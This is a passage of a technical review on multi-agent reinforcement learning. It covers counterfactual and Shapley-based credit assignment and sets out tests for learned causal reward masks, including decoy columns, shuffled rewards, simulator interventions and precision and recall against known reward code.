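When nobody can rerun the task, a causal model learned from recorded episodes can stand in for it. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) fits such a model and uses it to simulate what would have happened if some agents had moved at random. It then uses Shapley values to divide the outcome among the agents. Tests on four tasks with two or three agents, including Cooperative Navigation, took less than a second per task on an ordinary processor.

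There is only weak evidence that the resulting credit is right. The tests used only 90 short episodes, with agents that followed simple greedy rules instead of trained policies. In Cooperative Navigation, the three agents' scores were −6.6, −9.4 and −10.5. By MACIE's definition, a negative score means that the team would have done better if the agent had moved at random, but elsewhere the paper describes the same numbers as improvements from having the agents active. These interpretations contradict each other, so a reader can't tell whether the agents helped or hurt. MACIE also drew 12 to 15 random coalitions per task, although two agents can form only four coalitions and three can form only eight, so evaluating them all would have taken less computation.

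*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* addresses delay more carefully, but it divides credit among a single agent's actions over time, not among teammates. It replays a recorded episode with some actions replaced by those of a baseline policy. Wherever the replay matches the recording, the method reuses the recorded random events so that good luck doesn't count as skill.

In one example, an agent takes 13 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Picking up the key earns no immediate reward, and a mask for the reward at the goal would leave the key out. Yet picking up the key received about as much credit as unlocking the door five steps later.

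In the example, credit also depended heavily on the baseline policy. When the baseline acted at random, credit was nearly even across the steps, because almost any mistake would have ruined the episode. When the baseline could already walk towards the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit. Both results are correct, but they compare the agent with different alternatives.

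These attributions used 4,096 sampled coalitions for a single 13-step episode. Training can use far fewer. In one benchmark, simulating one alternative per episode doubled the simulation per episode but cut the number of episodes needed to a quarter or less. In a harder benchmark with 16 alternatives, the method needed fewer episodes than the other methods but more simulation overall.

### How much of the effect goes through a teammate?

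Suppose that the midfielder actually kept the ball and the team didn't score, but a pass would have led to a goal. The missing pass cost the team 1 point. An analyst may also want to know how much of that point depended on the striker. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, define a measure for this that compares three versions of events:

1. The midfielder passes, and everyone responds naturally.
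2. The midfielder keeps the ball, as in the actual match.
3. The midfielder keeps the ball, but the striker makes the moves from version 1, while the other agents make the moves from version 2.

The effect through the striker is the difference in outcome between versions 3 and 2, which is 0 here because the striker shoots without a ball. The effect through the ball alone is also 0, because a striker who receives the ball but acts as in the actual match doesn't shoot. The pass and the striker's response change the outcome only together, so the two separate effects don't add up to the full point.

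*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by measuring two parts. The first is the effect that goes through all the agents' later actions. The second is how much of the outcome would be lost if the agents responded to the change but the state didn't. In the football example, the first part is 0 and the second is 1. The parts now add up to the total effect, but only because the method counts everything that needs both the ball and the striker as an effect of the ball.

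They tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment, where an AI system recommends treatments and a clinician can override it. In one case where treatment failed, they estimated that a different decision by the clinician at step 10 would have had an 82 percent chance of saving the patient. About 37 percentage points of this came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and about 45 from the change in the patient's condition. The method then uses Shapley values to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI, because their separate effects don't generally add up either. Across 8,728 alternative actions, the discrepancy was as large as 95 percent.

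Such effects through other agents are common in this simulator. In the earlier paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues looked at failed treatments where a different action by the AI would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly well, close to 40 percent of these actions had an effect of more than 75 percentage points through the clinician's responses alone. An explanation that ignored the clinician would give a badly wrong account of how the AI's treatment choices affected the patient.

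These calculations need a strong causal model because the log doesn't determine the effects. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that even experimental data wouldn't be enough, so they assume "noise monotonicity". This means that each variable's possible values have an order, and raising the variable's noise term never moves it down that order. In a test where they knew the true model, assuming the wrong order sometimes caused large errors.

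### Amounts without names

A mask does name variables, whereas the other methods in this section attach their numbers to agents, actions or moments. If one of those methods shows that robot 1's contribution in the warehouse has fallen by 3 points, we still don't know whether the robot dropped its crate, stopped farther from the station or ran its motor harder. A correct mask for its reward lists load, position and motor power, and excludes the battery, so a technician would at least know which variables to check. The decomposition for the sepsis simulator comes closest to naming variables, but it gives one score to the patient's whole state at each step, so it can show that step 13 was decisive but not whether the reason was blood pressure or oxygen.

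One could combine the two by changing the variables that a mask marks, one at a time, in a model of the team reward and recording the result. In the landmark example, moving agent 1 from 1 metre away to the landmark raises the reward by 1 point, while moving it back to 3 metres changes nothing. Neither the mask entry of 1 nor the Shapley value of 2 contains that information.

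## How can a learned mask be tested as a causal claim?

Each mask entry makes a definite claim: changing this variable alone can, or cannot, change this agent's reward. Researchers can check such claims without relying on scores or on whether a heatmap looks plausible. Six tests, roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding, are:

| Test | What a bad result would refute | Reported for GRD | Reported for MACCA (preprint) |
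|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with other seeds | The method finds one answer in the data | Mask density only | Mask density only |
| Add decoy columns | The method rejects variables that don't matter | Partly, with noise added after training | No |
| Randomise the rewards | The picture depends on the rewards | No | No |
| Compare with the reward code | The marked variables are the true parents | By eye | By eye |
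| Intervene in the simulator | A particular entry is right | No | No |
| Change the policy behind the data | The mask describes the rules, not the agents' habits | No | Four kinds of recording, but no comparison of masks |

The table leaves out CAST because the abstracts that Zhang and colleagues have published for it mention a visualisation but none of these tests.

### Other seeds

Zhang and colleagues ran GRD with five seeds, and Wang and colleagues did the same for MACCA in the particle simulators, so both groups could have compared masks across seeds without extra training. Both papers instead report the masks' average density, which can be the same even when the masks have no variables in common. For example, if one run keeps variables 1 to 7 out of 54 and another keeps variables 8 to 14, both masks have a density of 0.13.

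A better measure is the number of entries that are on in both masks, divided by the number that are on in at least one. Two masks with seven entries each, five of them shared, have an overlap of 5/9, or 0.56. Two random masks of that size would share about one entry.

The reward rules don't change with the seed, so if static masks differ between runs, some of them must be wrong. Comparing runs could also expose the problem of splitting a team reward. If some runs swapped two agents' masks, each heatmap would look tidy by itself, but the heatmaps would differ between runs. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the masks are correct, because all runs use the same data, penalty and type of starting values, which can lead to the same error in each.

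### Decoys

A decoy is a column that researchers add to the log, knowing what a correct mask should do with it. The simplest decoy is a real column with its rows shuffled, which keeps the column's range of values but breaks its connection with the reward. If training switches on 2 of 20 such decoys, it probably also switches on at least a tenth of the irrelevant real columns, which are harder to reject because they are often correlated with the causes.

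Another test is to add a copy of a real cause to the inputs. If the original's mask entry then falls to 0, an entry of 0 doesn't mean that a variable is irrelevant. Changing a variable's units, such as from metres to centimetres, should not change the mask.

The most demanding decoys are features that predict well in training without being causes. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a tool that adds such features to standard tasks. They reveal the best action during training and become noise at test time. The tool tests policies, but a similar feature that reveals the reward would test a mask.

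GRD's policies withstood noise in Ant's 84 unused variables, but this was not a decoy test of the mask. Zhang and colleagues added the noise, with a standard deviation of up to 1, only when they evaluated finished policies, and GRD's mask had already removed those variables from the policy's input.

Any mask with those 84 zeros would pass, whatever its entries for the other 27 variables. Even a mask of all zeros would pass, since a policy that sees nothing does equally badly with and without noise. The simulator supplies the score, not the reward model, so the experiment tests the policy's inputs.

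Filling the 84 columns with noise during training would make this a test of the reward arrows. The columns would vary, and GRD would have to learn that they don't help predict the return. Researchers could then count how many of the 84 arrows to the reward stayed on.

### Randomised rewards

This test comes from research on saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) argued that these maps should change when the network's parameters change. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, a gradient-based explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so new weights must give a new explanation. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively, layer by layer, or in only one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after.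 In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods examined in the original work fully passed the randomisation check. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced similar maps whether the network had learned from real or random labels. Some numerical similarity measures distinguished the two cases even where the maps looked alike, so the result can depend on the measure. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists three measures from the original work, including the rank correlation between two maps. Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, reports a low rank correlation after randomisation as evidence for its own maps.

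A method that fails a check isn't always faulty, though. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images, so it used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, two methods highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. One of them was guided backpropagation, which had done badly in the original test.

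Shuffling the rewards is a more useful test of a reward mask than randomising the weights. GRD's mask entries are themselves parameters, so randomising them changes the mask automatically and reveals little. Researchers could instead shuffle the team rewards among the rows of MACCA's log, retrain, and redraw the heatmap. If the heatmap still emphasised the landmark offsets, the emphasis would come from the columns' scales, the starting values or the penalty. A flexible model can memorise some shuffled rewards, so a few entries may stay on, but they shouldn't form the same pattern.

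A finer version would test how the reward is split between agents. In the particle tasks, Wang and colleagues had each agent's true reward and stored only the sum. They could shuffle agent 1's rewards over time before adding them to the other agents' rewards. Agent 1's row of the mask should then become empty while the other rows stay the same. If agent 2's row changed instead, the mask would be assigning credit to the wrong agent.

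Another test is to change the reward rule and check whether the mask changes with it. The log of Cooperative Navigation contains the agents' positions, so researchers can recompute every reward without the collision penalty. Mask entries that were on only because of collisions should then switch off.

### Precision and recall against known code

When the reward code is available, researchers can write down the true mask and count errors. As a small example, take two agents on a line. Agent 1 loses a point for every metre between it and a landmark, and another point if agent 2 is less than 0.3 metres away. The simulator computes the reward before anything moves. Agent 1 is at 2.0 metres, agent 2 at 2.8 and the landmark at 3.0, so agent 1's reward is −1. The log has five columns:

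| | Position | Velocity | Offset to landmark | Offset to agent 2 | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value now | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| True mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Learned mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The learned mask could come from recordings in which the agents seldom collide and position predicts the distance well because the landmark seldom moves.

Precision is the share of switched-on entries that are correct, which here is 1 out of 2, or 0.5. Recall is the share of true parents that the mask includes, which is also 1 out of 2. Counting all correct entries would be misleading, because the learned mask and a blank mask each get three out of five right. With seven true parents among 54 variables, a blank mask would get 87 percent of entries right.

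Counting errors in a soft mask requires a threshold. A common alternative is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real link has a higher mask value than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Mask2Cause* (2026) learns causal graphs from time series using a mask inside an attention layer, the part of the network that combines information from different variables. Replacing its masking formula with simple multiplication lowered the AUROC by 0.08 on one benchmark and 0.21 on another. The masks in GRD and MACCA multiply inputs instead of attention weights, so multiplication may not reduce their accuracy in the same way, but testing this requires a known graph.

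Comparing learned graphs with known ones does reveal errors. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) compares a learned graph with the true one for Cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. Most links match, but the link from the pole's rotation speed to the cart's next speed got too low a probability, perhaps because the data contained little evidence of it. The true graph also depends on what the model predicts. If the model predicted the cart's position directly, the current position would be a parent of the next one, but this model predicts changes in the state, so the true graph does not include that link.

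The Chemical environment, a simulation of interacting objects, also has known graphs. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) uses it to compare the graphs that several methods learn. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) uses a version in which the graph changes with the state of the objects. A similar task with known rewards would be suitable for testing MACCA's dynamic masks, because researchers would know the correct mask in each state.

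Comparing a learned mask with a known graph is a reliable test only if the graph is accurate. *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MTG-Causal-RL, a benchmark based on the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. In its graph, six variables directly affect the probability of winning, including the difference between the players' life totals. But the researchers designed the graph by hand from theories of strategy, and the software calculates the effect of an intervention from the graph's equations without playing out the game. A method that recovered this graph would match the designers' assumptions about the game, which could be wrong.

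One of their agents also has a loss term that rewards agreement with the effects the graph predicts. Several of these correlations became positive during training, but that isn't independent evidence for the graph, because the agent was trained to agree with it. On one deck, the agent won 70.6 percent of its games with this term and 73.3 percent without it, so the term brought no visible gain in wins.

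None of these benchmarks tests how a team reward is split among agents. The particle simulators could, because their code computes a reward for each agent. Researchers would have to publish the exact formula, derive the true masks and report precision and recall for each agent's row. They could also compare the estimated individual rewards with the true ones. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison across time steps for GRD. They plotted estimated and true rewards in Ant episodes, and the curves matched well. That is direct evidence for the reward model, but a model with every mask entry on might match the true rewards too.

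### Moving one thing at a time

An intervention doesn't require anyone to read the reward code. Researchers save a state of the simulator, change one thing, and compare the reward at that step with the original. They should keep the random numbers the same in both runs. In the example with two agents, five interventions give these results:

| Intervention | Columns that change | Reward | What it shows about the learned mask |
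|---|---|---|---|
| Move agent 2 to 2.1 | Offset to agent 2 | −1 → −2 | The 0 for this offset is wrong |
| Move the landmark to 3.5 | Offset to landmark | −1 → −1.5 | The 1 for this offset is right |
| Move both agents and the landmark by 1 metre | Position | −1 → −1 | The 1 for position may be wrong |
| Change the message to 1 | Message | −1 → −1 | The 0 for the message may be right |
| Move agent 1 to 3.0 | Position and both offsets | −1 → −1 | Nothing about any single entry |

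The first intervention changed only the offset to agent 2, and the reward fell by a point, so that offset is a parent of the reward. A single change in reward is enough to refute a 0 in the mask, but an unchanged reward doesn't refute a 1. For example, moving agent 2 from 2.8 to 2.5 would have had no effect, because the agents would still have been 0.5 metres apart. To show that position doesn't matter, researchers would have to repeat the third intervention from many states and with shifts of different sizes.

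In the last row, moving agent 1 onto the landmark adds a point for distance but subtracts one for the collision. The reward stays the same even though both factors affect it, so it matters what else changes when the agent moves.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call this kind of manipulation a "fat-hand" intervention because it unintentionally changes other relevant things. They contrast it with a "distortion", which changes the image a network receives but not the state of the game. Changing one number in a mask model's input is similar to a distortion. It shows how the model responds, but the simulator may have no state in which only that number differs.

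In 90 papers on reinforcement learning, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. They then tested a well-known claim about the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to remove bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a gap, or tunnel, in the wall of bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move. Atrey and colleagues shifted and mirrored the bricks in the game itself, and the highlight did not reliably follow the tunnel.

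This result concerns what affects the actions of one kind of agent, not what causes its reward. But the same procedure works for masks. It turns the claim that the landmark offsets drive agent 1's reward into a prediction about how that reward changes when someone moves a landmark.

### Which changes are physically possible?

In the small example, researchers could change each of the five columns alone. In Cooperative Navigation, most columns can't change alone. Along one axis, the possibilities are:

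- Changing an agent's velocity changes one of the 54 entries.
- Moving a landmark changes three, one offset for each agent.
- Moving all agents and landmarks together changes three, the agents' positions.
- Moving one agent changes eight: its position and seven offsets.

No experiment in the simulator can therefore change agent 2's offset to a landmark while everything else in the log stays fixed.

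Researchers can test groups of entries instead. If moving landmark 1 changes agent 1's reward but none of the affected entries is on in agent 1's mask, the mask is wrong. A mask that contains only agent 1's own offsets would correctly pass this test when agent 2 moves, because one of those offsets also changes and so carries information about agent 2.

Agents' own actions are easier to change. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adds a small random shift to each action before the simulator carries it out. The resulting states follow from the simulator's physics, so no impossible combinations occur. The method uses many such episodes to learn a single summary variable that explains how the shifts affect the total reward. Heatmaps show which states and actions, at which times, contribute to it.

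The method was first tested on ten artificial causal models, each with nine possible causes and a known correct summary, which it found. It was then applied to trained policies. One policy for swinging up a pendulum did better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical, and a comparison of average rewards from the two sides confirmed this. For a robot that plays table tennis, the heatmaps suggested that balls near the outer edge of the table were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted that explanation.

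This work, which Kekić and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, explains a policy's total reward, including delayed effects, so its heatmaps aren't reward masks. But random shifts would also be a good test of MACCA's action entries. If shifting agent 2's action changes agent 1's reward at the same step, agent 1's mask must have a 1 for that action. This test requires a simulator or a real team, because researchers can't shift actions in an old recording.

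### A different policy

Even without interventions, researchers can check whether a mask still predicts rewards when the agents' behaviour changes. In the warehouse log where robot 1 always starts with a full battery, a model whose mask includes battery charge instead of position predicts the reward perfectly. If later shifts start at 80 percent, the robot has 50 percent left at the 6-metre mark. In the original log, the robot had that charge at the station, so the model predicts a reward of 2 when the true reward is −2. A model whose mask includes position would still predict the reward correctly.

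Wang and colleagues already had four kinds of recording suited to this test. They could have trained on expert play and measured the prediction error on random play, or compared the masks directly. A fair comparison would have required the same penalty weight for every recording, but they set it separately for each. Dynamic masks can also differ simply because the agents visit different states, so researchers should feed the same states to each trained mask network.

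GRD's snapshots can't replace this test because the robot's policy improves while the mask is still training. A later mask therefore reflects both new behaviour and more training.

If a mask entry is on for random play but off for expert play, it may be a real cause that experts seldom trigger, such as a collision, or a proxy that predicts the reward only in the random recordings. An intervention in the simulator can distinguish these explanations.

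### Tasks with no individual reward to check

Unlike the particle simulators, the StarCraft battles give only a reward for the whole team. Tests with seeds, decoys, shuffled rewards and different policies still work, but precision and recall can't be calculated because there are no true individual masks.

One way around this is to keep the recorded battles but invent the rewards. Researchers could define each marine's reward as, say, its own health minus that of the nearest enemy, and train on the sum of these rewards. They would then know the correct masks because they wrote the formula. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng et al., 2025) takes a similar approach to visual data, using simulations whose causal structure researchers can configure. A good result would show that the method can handle states as complex as StarCraft's, but not that it splits the game's real reward correctly.

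Interventions can test only part of the mask against the real reward. If a variable is off in every agent's mask, changing it should leave the team reward the same. A single counterexample would show that at least one agent's mask is wrong, but not which agent's. There may be no correct answer to that question, because the game doesn't define individual rewards.
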